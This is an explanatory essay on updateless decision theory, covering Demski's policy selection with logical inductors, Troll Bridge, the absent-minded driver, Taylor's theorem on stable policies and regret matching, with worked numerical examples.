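Because of this, the advice to put off thinking about a situation until it arises does not always apply. The search should start with the policy entries that others will read soon, even if the agent is unlikely to need them. The default also matters much more for a predictable agent than for one that nobody can predict, because a weak predictor may see little besides the default. In a comment on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), jessicata says that an agent should, where it is useful, commit itself early in *logical time*, meaning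 early in the order in which it works things out, so that even predictors with little computing power can tell what it will do.

The discussion in *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes the resulting conflict. An agent that thinks for longer makes a better decision, but it has less influence over anyone who predicts it from its early reasoning. Committing at the first possible moment doesn't solve this. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) points out that an agent's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise such situations and decide what to do about them.

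## Choosing a policy early and letting later calculation feed it

An agent that would stop paying Omega once it had calculated the digit of pi could choose its policy earlier, when it understands the game but doesn't yet know the digit. Abram Demski made this a definite method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent thinks briefly, uses the resulting beliefs to choose a program, and then thinks for much longer. The program takes the beliefs from this longer thinking as input and returns an action.

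For this, the agent needs beliefs about mathematics that it can consult at any stage, including beliefs about its own calculations. Demski gets them from a logical inductor.

### Prices on mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence *φ* in a formal language has a share that pays 1 dollar if *φ* is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day *n*, written *P*_*n*(*φ*), is the agent's probability for *φ* on that day. An agent that assigns 10 per cent probability to "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" will buy or sell shares in that claim at 10 cents.

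Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of established sentences, and the prices are supposed to predict which sentences it will add. A *trader* is a program that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It is *efficient* if the time it takes to compute its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A value or loss is possible if it follows from some assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with what the theorem prover has established so far. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

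Suppose an agent always priced claims of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle the claim, and then sell another. Only about a tenth of the claims would turn out true, so the trader would earn an average of 40 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit. An inductor's prices for these claims therefore have to approach 10 cents, if there is no quick way to predict the digits.

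Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that produces such prices. It works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and adds up their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

For example, suppose two traders have equal weight and bet on one sentence with price *p*. One trader orders 0.6 − *p* shares, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The other orders 0.3 − *p* shares. Together they order 0.9 − 2*p*, which is zero at a price of 45 cents. At that price one trader buys 0.15 shares, the other sells 0.15, and the market takes no risk. If the sentence is false, the buyer loses money and has less to bet with later. Suitable prices always exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the price.

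The algorithm limits the combined order's gain to half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, for a total of less than 1 dollar. But each trader contributes only a small fraction of the combined order, so the limit on its own winnings is much higher. Trader number 20 with a budget of 10 dollars has a weight of 1 in 2^30, and the proof guarantees only that its winnings stay below about 3.2 billion dollars. The criterion permits profits that large because it rules out only unlimited ones.

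### What holds only in the limit

Over time, each price settles on a final value, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices satisfy the laws of probability, and the final price of any sentence that the axioms leave undecided is strictly between 0 and 1.

If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1 dollar as *n* grows, even if its proof comes much later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved conjectures after verifying enough of them.

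None of this determines the prices on a particular day. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with any others and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. There is also no general rule for how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence and every margin, the day from which its price stays within that margin of 1 dollar. Such a function could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm as impractical and note that it makes no decisions, even about what to think about.

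### From early beliefs to a program

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant described two problems with the obvious way to make decisions with an inductor, which is to take the action with the highest expected utility at current prices. The agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, and it has no way to be updateless about its own calculations.

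Two other posts describe attempts to make an inductor updateless. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes that the agent already has a trustworthy theory of what would have followed from a different strategy, which nobody has. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* uses an agent that is uncertain which logical theory is true. The attempt fails because every theory that gets ordinary arithmetic right gives the same value for any given digit of pi, so uncertainty about which theory is true is different from uncertainty about the result of a calculation.

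Demski starts instead from the ignorance that every inductor has early on. His method applies to a numbered sequence of decision problems. In problem *n*, the agent eventually runs its inductor to stage *n*, but it chooses its program at a much earlier stage *m* = *f*(*n*):

best_*n* = argmax over *p* in *C*_*n* of E_*m*[*U*(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p*]

policy_*n* = a random member of *C*_*n* if the agent is exploring, otherwise best_*n*

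action in problem *n* = policy_*n*(*P*_*n*)

*C*_*n* is the set of candidate programs, E_*m* is an expectation calculated from the early prices, and *U*(*x*) is the agent's utility in problem *x*. The unknown *x* replaces *n* because sentences that mention a very large *n* can be too long for the early market to trade. The agent therefore estimates how well a program does across all problems with the same early stage. For example, if *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, rounded down, then problems 1,000,000 to 1,002,000 all have an early stage of 1,000. The chosen program can look at the true *n* later.

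Suppose *n* is 1,000,000 steps, *f*(*n*) is 1,000, and Omega asks for its 10 dollars because the digit is odd. For simplicity, suppose also that a run settles every calculation shorter than itself and gives even odds on the rest.

| Steps needed to compute the digit | Probability of odd after 1,000 steps | Early score for paying | Program chosen | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1/2 | 45 | Pay, whatever the later prices are | Pay |
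| 500 | 1 | −10 | Refuse | Refuse |

With the harder digit, the agent knows the answer long before it acts. It pays anyway because it has already chosen a program that takes the answer as an input but doesn't use it.

Other programs make full use of the later prices. When the agent can earn 10 dollars by saying whether a digit is odd or even, it can choose the program "give whichever answer has the higher later price". An inductor's early prices can support this choice because inductors learn to trust their own later prices, as Garrabrant and colleagues proved. Roughly, the early probability of a sentence is at least about 80 per cent on the supposition that its later price will be above 80 cents.

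Someone in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) also pointed out that an early choice of program seems to handle both Omega's demand and an ordinary bet on a digit. The search loop had to identify which results to keep out of its scores, but with this method the agent can calculate anything after the early stage, and the program determines how each result affects the action.

Demski claims only that the agent converges to paying Omega as *n* grows, if the digits remain too hard for the market at stage *f*(*n*). This does not imply that an agent with a million steps would pay, since its prices after 1,000 steps might be nonsense. Demski also assumes, for simplicity, that the traders have exponential rather than polynomial time.

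### Exploration and the set of programs

In the *5-and-10 problem*, an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Garrabrant used it to show what can go wrong when an agent relies on an inductor's prices to choose between actions. If the early prices imply that taking the 10 would leave the agent 10 dollars worse off, it takes the 5. The prices for what would happen if it took the 10 come from conditional bets, which are void unless it does. Traders who are wrong about the 10 therefore never lose money, and the mistake can last forever.

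Demski solves this by having the agent explore, occasionally running a candidate program at random. Suppose it explores in one problem out of 100 and picks "take 5" or "take 10" with equal probability. It then takes the 10 in at least one problem out of 200, and the pessimistic traders lose money each time it does. Once they have lost enough, the agent takes the 10 whenever it is not exploring, and earns 9.975 dollars on average.

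The agent's exploration must not be predictable from the early market's prices. Otherwise those prices could imply that taking the 10 is harmless when the agent explores but ruinous when it doesn't. Demski makes exploration unpredictable by defining it in terms of the early prices. For example, a sentence could state that its own price at stage *f*(*n*) is below 1 cent, and the agent could explore whenever that sentence is true. A price below 1 cent would make the sentence true and worth buying, while a higher price would make it false and worth selling.

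Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of such a sentence converges to the threshold, here 1 cent. In their analogy, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. Your confidence should end up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

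The set of candidates has to grow so that it eventually includes the best program, but it has to grow slowly. If the agent has 1,000 candidates and explores in one problem out of 100, it tries each candidate at random about once in 100,000 problems. If it adds programs faster than it gathers evidence about them, most of its estimates are poor, and the program that looks best is likely to be one it has overestimated, as in the search loop.

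An inductor can correct this kind of error if the set grows slowly enough. Suppose the winning program's estimate is regularly 4 dollars too high. A trader can't tell exactly which program will win, because its orders have to vary continuously with prices. But it can bet against every program whose estimate is within 1 dollar of the highest. Its bets on programs the agent doesn't run are void, and its bets on the winner make money on average, so the market cannot keep overestimating the winners. This works only if the trader has time to find all the leading candidates. Demski did not calculate how slowly the set must grow, but thought it quite likely that some rate would work.

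The candidate programs can be short because the longer run of the inductor does most of the computation. One candidate is "take the action with the highest expected utility at the later prices". In a game with another player, a program might only have to look up the probability that the other player will cooperate.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is usually much more powerful than the agent. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent is more powerful. An open box holds 1,000 dollars, and the predictor puts a million in a closed box if it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take only the closed box. The predictor runs its inductor to stage *g*(*n*), which is earlier than *n*, so the agent has time to simulate the predictor and find out what is in the closed box before choosing.

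If the agent chooses after finding out, it takes both boxes, because the open box adds 1,000 dollars whether or not the closed one is full. Even a weak predictor can learn this pattern over a long sequence of problems, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent ends up with 1,000 dollars, which is 999,000 less than it would have received without the extra computing power.

Suppose that *n* is 1,000,000 and *g*(*n*) is 100,000.

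| Early stage *f*(*n*) | Does the agent know the prediction when it chooses its program? | Program chosen | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | Take only the closed box | 1,000,000 |
| 200,000 | Yes | Take both boxes | 1,000 |

When the early stage is 1,000, the predictor has time to repeat the agent's whole calculation for choosing a program, so its prediction depends on the choice. The early prices reflect this dependence, and the agent chooses the program they associate with a full box. It can then simulate the predictor without harm, because its program will ignore the result. When the early stage is 200,000, the agent already knows the prediction when it chooses, and the program "take both boxes" looks 1,000 dollars better than taking one.

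The agent can also exploit the 95 per cent cutoff if it has a source of randomness that the predictor cannot foresee. It can take only the closed box just over 95 per cent of the time and both boxes otherwise, which earns it nearly 50 dollars more on average. This trick fails if the predictor fills the closed box in proportion to its confidence, because each percentage point of confidence is then worth 10,000 dollars, while taking both boxes one percentage point more often gains only 10 dollars.

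In the original version of the problem, the agent and the predictor both use proofs. The agent has more time, but the predictor has stronger axioms, which let it prove what the agent will do. With inductors, only time matters, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts this problem with counterfactual mugging. An agent that decides early about the boxes gets the million itself, whereas an agent that pays Omega loses 10 dollars to benefit a branch it no longer believes in. The post calls the first kind of case "all-upside" and the second "mixed-upside". A commenter objected that the agent facing an empty box doesn't gain either, because its policy helps by preventing that situation. The reply conceded this but maintained that taking one box is an improvement however the probabilities shift, while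 paying Omega is a gamble that depends on the prior. This suggests that a method could have firm guarantees for box problems even if it needs compromises for counterfactual mugging.

An agent may also need not to know that it exists. Demski describes an agent whose creator wants flowers planted and runs the agent's program only if it will predictably plant them. Planting makes the agent worse off, but never having existed would be worse still. If the inductor's early probabilities leave open whether the creator ran the program, the agent chooses to plant. But if the designer gives the inductor axioms about the agent or data from its senses, the agent may infer very early that it exists, and planting then seems only to make it worse off.

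### The prisoner's dilemma

Demski conjectured that two agents of this kind might settle on a program he calls *NicerBot*, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its later prices assign to the other player's cooperation. Matching the other player's probability gives that player a reason to cooperate, and the small addition makes two such programs increasingly likely to cooperate. If each adds one percentage point per round, their probability of cooperating rises from 50 to 100 per cent in 50 rounds.

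But each player would gain by being slightly less nice. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 dollar and gives the other 3, and that NicerBot adds 5 percentage points to the other player's rate of cooperation. A player who always cooperates with NicerBot earns 2 dollars per round. One who cooperates 95 per cent of the time still gets full cooperation in return and earns 2.05. Demski thought that the players might stay close to NicerBot without settling on it, and expected the game to change dramatically if they fixed their programs at different stages, but he proved nothing about either case.

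### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, exploration can keep an agent from learning the best policy. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. If it crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The best policy is to cross whenever it is not exploring. But an agent that starts out pessimistic about crossing does so only when it explores, so the bridge blows up every time, which seems to confirm its pessimism.

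Demski argues that even an agent with good initial beliefs will end up refusing to cross. The argument relies on *Löb's theorem*: if a proof system can prove "if this system proves *S*, then *S* is true", then it can prove *S*. Let *S* be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that by stage *f*(*n*) the theorem prover has proved *S*.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then either it is exploring or the program it rated best told it to cross.
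3. Given a proof of *S*, the early prices put the value of crossing at 0, which is less than 5. So the best-rated program does not cross, provided that *n* is large enough for the prices to respect the proof.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
5. So if the theorem prover has proved *S*, then *S* is true.
6. The agent's own theorem prover can follow steps 1 to 5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *S*.
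7. The early prices then favour staying put, and the agent crosses only when it explores.

The agent avoids the bridge because it can prove that it would cross only while exploring, and it can prove this because such a proof would make it avoid the bridge. A slower-growing *f* only delays the proof, since *f*(*n*) eventually becomes large enough for it to appear.

Demski wrote that he had not checked this sketch in detail. In the comments, Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial money strongly favoured crossing. Demski answered that the trader would lose everything at once if prices jump to 1 dollar as soon as the theorem prover proves a sentence. He was less sure about inductors whose prices move towards 1 dollar quickly but not immediately, and agreed that the argument needed a more careful check.

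If the argument holds, no choice of *f* makes the method safe in every problem. The problem is arguably unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the troll responds to whether the agent is exploring and not just to what the agent does or would do. Even so, the agent could cross safely whenever it is not exploring, and it doesn't cross because of a valid proof about itself.

### How long the early run should last

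The main difficulty is choosing *f*. If the agent fixes its program too early, its beliefs are chaotic and it may choose something absurd. If it waits too long, it already knows the digit or the prediction it should have ignored. Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on this choice.

Suppose that an inductor's prices become sensible after 1,000 steps.

| *f*(*n*) | Length of the early run when *n* is 1,000,000 | Smallest *n* with an early run of 1,000 steps |
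|---|---|---|
| *n*/2 | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Square root of *n* | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Logarithm of *n* (base 2) | About 20 | About 10^301 |

With *n*/2, the agent chooses sensibly almost from the start, but in the millionth problem it refuses Omega for any digit that takes fewer than 500,000 steps to compute. The logarithm, which Demski mentions as a possible choice, would leave the agent uncertain about even very easy digits, but the agent would never run long enough to have sensible early beliefs.

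There is also no natural level of ignorance from which to choose a policy. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* asked how much an agent should know about prime numbers if Omega uses the primality of a large number as its coin. Suppose the number has 100 digits. Omega asks for 10 dollars if the number is not prime, and if it is prime, Omega gives 100 dollars to agents that would have paid.

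| What the agent knows when it chooses its program | Probability that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes | 50% | +45 |
| How rare primes are among 100-digit numbers | About 0.4% | About −9.5 |
| Also that this number has no factor below a million | About 11% | About +1.8 |
| The result of a full test | 0% | −10 |

The right program changes with each step of the calculation, and it isn't obvious which row the agent should use. The top row looks foolish, because an agent that ignores how rare primes are could lose money to anyone who knows. But the agent can't just use its best information, because that leads to the bottom row.

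The agent might do better to consider how Omega chose its question. Suppose Omega asks for 10 dollars because the second prime number is not 4. No sensible agent was ever unsure about this. If Omega looked for false statements, the agent should refuse, even if it would once have been unsure about them. But if Omega picks statements by a process that selects true ones half the time, paying is a good policy on average, even when the particular statement is obviously false. Two participants in the same discussion reached roughly this view. This approach turns part of the uncertainty about mathematics into uncertainty about Omega, which an ordinary prior can handle. But the agent still has to work out how Omega responds to policies, and that calculation may also reveal whether the statement is true.

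Another comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that an agent that relies on proofs and is too weak to calculate a digit also can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate. The agent therefore can't rule out that Omega will find the digit quickly. If Omega can prove that the digit is even, it can also prove "if the digit is odd, the agent pays", since anything follows from a false premise, and it will then reward every agent.

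An inductor can at least estimate from experience how hard the digit is to calculate. If it gives probability *h* to the digit being too hard for Omega, paying is better than refusing by an average of 45 × *h* − 5 × (1 − *h*) dollars. This is positive when *h* is above 10 per cent, so the agent doesn't need to be certain that the digit is too hard.

Richard Ngo suggested in a comment on Demski's post that the agent could choose in more stages. It would use the inductor's beliefs at stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) to decide how to use the beliefs at stage *f*(*n*), and use those to decide how to act on the beliefs at stage *n*. If *f* is the square root and *n* is a million, the stages are 31, 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. The agent could use its beliefs at 31 steps to decide, for example, whether to choose its program at 1,000 steps or wait.

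Demski answered that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about what an agent should ignore, because there are serious risks on both sides. An AI system that ignores too much could give control to entities we don't think exist. One that ignores too little could miss opportunities to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. Martín Soto agreed that extra stages can help in particular cases, but said the trade-off remains, because each stage adds protection against harmful knowledge but also gives more influence to a very early and possibly silly choice.

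Soto concluded that the problem has no general solution. The agent must learn enough that its beliefs aren't chaotic, without learning anything it should have ignored. To stop at exactly the right point, it would already have to know which information is harmful, and finding that out can require learning the information. This seems right as a claim about all possible environments. It doesn't make every *f* equally good in a particular environment, and Soto allowed that some choices may tend to work better in our world.

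*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, part of the series by Appel discussed earlier, considers letting the computing time depend on the question. The early inductor would supply an algorithm, instead of a table of prices, to answer its later self's queries. A question about item 145,253,846 in a sequence might get a number of steps proportional to 145,253,846, or to its square. This algorithm could answer questions too large for the early market's table. But someone still has to choose how fast the allowance grows, and if it grows faster than the time needed to compute a digit of pi at that position, the answer can reveal the digit.

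### Racing to decide first

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski expressed more doubt about the whole approach. He compared his method with *UDT2*, a version of updateless decision theory that decides as it goes how long to think before choosing a program. In both, thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent could use its early beliefs to choose the program "wait and think before committing", but only if those beliefs correctly reflect how bad they are, which logical induction does not guarantee.

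The trouble is worse when several agents try to decide early. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 10, a driver who swerves gets 0, and both get −100 if neither swerves. If one agent fixes its program after 1,000 steps and the other after 2,000, the second may be able to work out that the first will never swerve, and its best response is then to swerve. The second agent would have done better to choose after 900 steps, but then the first would want to choose after 800.

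Each agent gains by choosing sooner and with less information, although a whole policy is harder to choose than a single action. If both choose at the same stage, neither can respond to the other, and both may commit to keep going. Demski described this as a race to make the most uninformed decision.

Agents that learn from experience can often tell how others will behave. Updateless agents lack this advantage if they fix their policies before learning, and they have no reason to assume they all start from the same prior. Demski concluded that agents need some form of learning to settle on a good way of playing together. But repeated play doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because many patterns of behaviour, including very bad ones, can sustain themselves. A commenter noted that such games have no best player, since the best strategy depends on who else is playing.

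Demski still thought that agents should be updateless about ordinary observations, but no longer thought that this made sense for logical uncertainty. He doubted, as Soto later did, that the two can be cleanly separated. He suggested that an agent might learn when to act as an updateless agent would, instead of relying on a fixed prior from the start.

The 2017 method also leaves the agent with a program that it can't revise. Demski thought the chosen program would probably have no reason to replace itself with another of similar speed, because it could use the later prices to predict what the other would do and then do the same. He did not prove this, and he wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the question of when an agent would preserve its own way of deciding. Löb's theorem, which also causes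 the trouble at the bridge, had been an obstacle in earlier work on agents that must prove their actions acceptable. Agents that reason with probabilities can avoid that obstacle, and the paper sketches basic results for expected-utility maximisers under several versions of updateless decision theory.

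## Improving a policy one decision at a time

Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about its policy after choosing it. The cheapest way to do this is to leave nearly all of the policy alone and reconsider one entry:

1. Pick one decision point and hold the rest of the policy fixed.
2. For each action available there, work out the prior expected utility of the whole policy with that action in place.
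3. Switch to the action with the highest score, if this raises the score.
4. Go on to the next decision point, and stop after a full pass in which no entry has changed.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose default is to refuse switches to paying when it considers its policy's entry for tails, because refusing scores 0 and paying scores 45. An agent using backward induction also considers one decision at a time, but it would refuse because it scores each action after updating on the history.

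In the ten-step problem with two actions and two observations, a full pass tests 1,023 alternative policies instead of 9 × 10^307. The procedure must stop because every switch raises the score and there are finitely many deterministic policies, but it may need more than a few passes. It stops at a local optimum, which in the coin game can mean taking 10 dollars on both sides instead of 20.

Testing changes to two entries at once solves the coin game. The ten-step problem has 522,753 pairs of entries, few enough for a computer to test, but if an improvement requires changing three entries together, testing pairs may not reveal it. The agent can also start again from a random policy. In the coin game, starting from a random policy and revising the two entries in random order leads to the better policy half the time, so the chance that ten independent attempts all miss it is about one in a thousand.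 In a larger game, the share of starting policies that lead to the best one may be tiny.

Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson described the same procedure in 2001 and called it *single policy updating*. They applied it to *limited-memory influence diagrams*, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and payoffs. Arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker knows when she makes it, and she need not remember what she knew at earlier decisions. In general the procedure ends at a local optimum. In diagrams that Lauritzen and Nilsson called soluble, updating each decision once in the right order reaches the best policy. In all limited-memory diagrams, each decision happens once and has its own rule. But if a predictor runs the agent's program before the agent acts, the same policy entry produces two decisions, and changing the entry changes both.

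### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example of this in 1997. A driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

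His policy has a single entry, the probability *p* of continuing when he reaches an exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, so the policy's prior expected utility is

4 × *p* × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*^2 = 4*p* − 3*p*^2.

Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The slope of the curve, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the policy is worth 4/3. Randomising helps because the driver needs one rule to give different results at the two exits. An agent that remembers everything never does strictly better by randomising when nobody is predicting it. Tewolde and colleagues give the more practical example of a recommendation system running on many phones that can't communicate for a day. If its designer wants to learn what users like, a deterministic policy is a poor choice because it shows everyone the same thing.

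Suppose the driver has adopted *p* = 2/3, reaches an exit, and wonders whether to stick to the plan. He expects to reach the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips. If he assigns probabilities in proportion to these expected visits, he is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with 2/5. He then considers what to do at this exit alone, assuming that he follows the plan at the other.

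| Choice at this exit | If it is the first (3/5) | If it is the second (2/5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing past the first exit is worth 2 because he will then leave at the second with probability 1/3 and drive past it with probability 2/3. The two choices tie, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

If his plan had been *p* = 1/2, the expected payoff would have been 2 for continuing and 4/3 for exiting. Multiplying the difference of 2/3 by the 1.5 exits he expects to reach gives 1, which is the slope of the planning curve at *p* = 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues prove this relationship in general. When the driver compares continuing with exiting, he is calculating the slope of the prior score, up to a positive factor.

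The result depends on combining the right beliefs with the right supposition. Suppose the driver keeps the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 but supposes that whatever he decides now, he also does at the other exit. He then maximises

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*^2) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. A policy of continuing one third of the time is worth only 1, so he has talked himself out of a better plan. He has counted the second exit twice, once in his beliefs and once by supposing that his choice carries over to it.

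The driver can make the broader supposition consistently by weighting each possible trip by its probability, however many exits it includes. Every trip includes at least one exit, so he learns nothing by reaching one, and he again maximises 4*p* − 3*p*^2. Tewolde and colleagues call this belief rule *generalized double halving* and pair it with evidential decision theory. They pair the rule based on expected visits, *generalized thirding*, with causal decision theory. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss. Philosophers disagree about whether she should assign a probability of one half or one third to being woken only once.

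### Every optimal policy is stable

Jessica Taylor's 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, shows that the driver's tie is an instance of a general result. The result covers any problem in which the agent chooses based only on its current observation. CDT is causal decision theory. SIA, the self-indication assumption, weights each situation by the expected number of times the agent is in it.

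A *memoryless Cartesian environment* consists of a set of states, including a starting state. In each state, the agent receives an observation, and its action determines the probabilities of the next state. The game ends at a terminal state, which has a utility, and the expected number of turns must be finite. "Cartesian" means that the problem description already separates the agent from the rest of the world. A predictor that simulates the agent becomes an extra state in which the agent observes and acts.

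Counterfactual mugging fits this description if Omega predicts by simulation. If the coin lands heads, Omega runs the agent's program and tells it that the coin landed tails. An agent that sees this message is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, so even a causal agent assigns paying an expected value of 45 dollars.

Taylor's theorem is that if a policy has the highest possible prior expected utility, then every action it sometimes takes is best by the causal, self-locating calculation. The proof runs as follows:

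1. Suppose that an optimal policy sometimes takes action *a* after observation *o*, although the calculation rates another action *b* higher.
2. Move a small probability *ε* from *a* to *b* at that observation.
3. The prior score changes by *ε* times a sum over all states with that observation. Each state contributes its expected visits multiplied by the advantage of *b* over *a* there. The remaining effects are of order *ε*^2, so they are negligible when *ε* is small enough.
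4. The sum is positive, because it is the self-locating comparison multiplied by a positive number.
5. The altered policy is therefore better, so the original was not optimal.

A commenter said that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of this result in their paper on the absent-minded driver, and another pointed to a paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry from the same year. Taylor's contribution to updateless decision theory was to connect the policy that looks best from the prior with a calculation an agent can do when it faces a decision.

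The calculation can also move an agent away from a bad policy. Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker runs the hitchhiker's program once to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, and the current policy is to refuse. Nobody rescues the hitchhiker, so the program runs only in the simulation. Paying in that one run would get the hitchhiker rescued, and the real run would then follow the old policy and keep the money, so paying looks better by a million dollars. The slope stays positive as the probability of paying rises to 1, so the hitchhiker ends up with the best policy.

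This works only because the program can't distinguish the two runs. Taylor also said it was unclear how to extend the analysis to problems such as Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent loses by calculating too much.

### Stable policies that are not the best

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. Suppose the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. His policy is always to leave, so he knows he is at the first exit. If he continues just this once, he will leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1. So he has no reason to change, although always continuing would get him 2.

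The planning curve is now 1 − *p* + 2*p*^2. It falls from 1 to 7/8 as *p* rises to 1/4, then rises to 2 at *p* = 1. An agent that starts at *p* = 0, changes *p* in small steps and accepts only improvements can't get past the dip. The entry-by-entry procedure can, because it changes a whole entry at a time, and switching from "leave" to "continue" at both exits doubles the score. But this procedure still fails in the coin game, where the agent would have to change two separate entries at once.

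| Game and policy | Value | Does departing from it once help? | Does changing one whole entry help? | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with payoffs 0, 4, 1: continue two thirds of the time | 4/3 | No | No | 4/3 |
| Driver with payoffs 1, 0, 2: always leave | 1 | No | Yes | 2 |
| Coin game: take 10 on both sides | 10 | No | No | 20 |

A policy can even pass the causal test when a small change would improve it. If the driver's payoffs are 0, 0 and 1, always leaving is worth nothing, and continuing once gains nothing. But continuing 1 per cent of the time is worth 0.0001. The slope at *p* = 0 is zero because the driver benefits only if he continues twice. Tewolde and colleagues found a similar example. They also proved that a policy passes the test if and only if it is a *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point*, or KKT point, of the prior score, which roughly means that no permitted small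 shift of probability raises the score at a positive rate.

### How hard it is to find a stable policy

Finding the best policy is NP-hard in these games. According to Tewolde and colleagues, whether finding a stable one is much easier depends on the precision required. Ordinary gradient ascent repeatedly moves the policy a short way up the slope, and the number of steps it needs grows as a power of 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the permitted error. This makes it practical for three decimal places of precision, but not for three hundred.

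If the allowed error can shrink exponentially with the length of the problem's description, finding a stable policy is at least as hard as any problem in the class *CLS* ("continuous local search"). These problems can be solved in principle by following a smooth slope until it leads no further, but computer scientists doubt that any fast method solves them all. The result holds even for games six moves deep with two actions at each decision point. It also holds for a separate group of games in which the player never reaches the same decision point twice, so the difficulty does not depend on absent-mindedness.

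This is probably still easier than finding the best policy. For a large group of games that includes the absent-minded driver, the problem is in CLS, and it can't be NP-hard unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most researchers believe they aren't. But finding a stable policy doesn't show how good it is. Deciding whether at least one stable policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether the value is reached by all policies that can't be improved by changing a whole entry.

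### Regret matching

The most successful local methods in recent tests belong to a family called *regret matching*. Game theorists developed it for repeated play, and programmers later used it to solve very large poker games. For each action at every decision point, the agent keeps a running tally of how much better that action would have done than the agent's current mixture of actions. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive tallies. The variant *regret matching+* also resets any negative tally to zero.

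In the original driver problem, with payoffs 0, 4 and 1, continuing scores 4 − 2*p* and leaving scores 4*p*, adding up both exits according to how often he reaches them. Starting from *p* = 1/2 with empty tallies, regret matching+ goes as follows:

| Step | Probability of continuing | Score for continuing | Score for leaving | New tallies (continue, leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 0.5, 0 |
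| 2 | 100% | 2 | 4 | 0.5, 2 |
| 3 | 20% | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.74, 1.44 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76, 1.40 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.77, 1.39 |

The first few steps overshoot by a lot, but by the fourth step the driver's policy is within about one percentage point of the best one. The driver doesn't need to choose a step size, because the growing tallies make later steps smaller.

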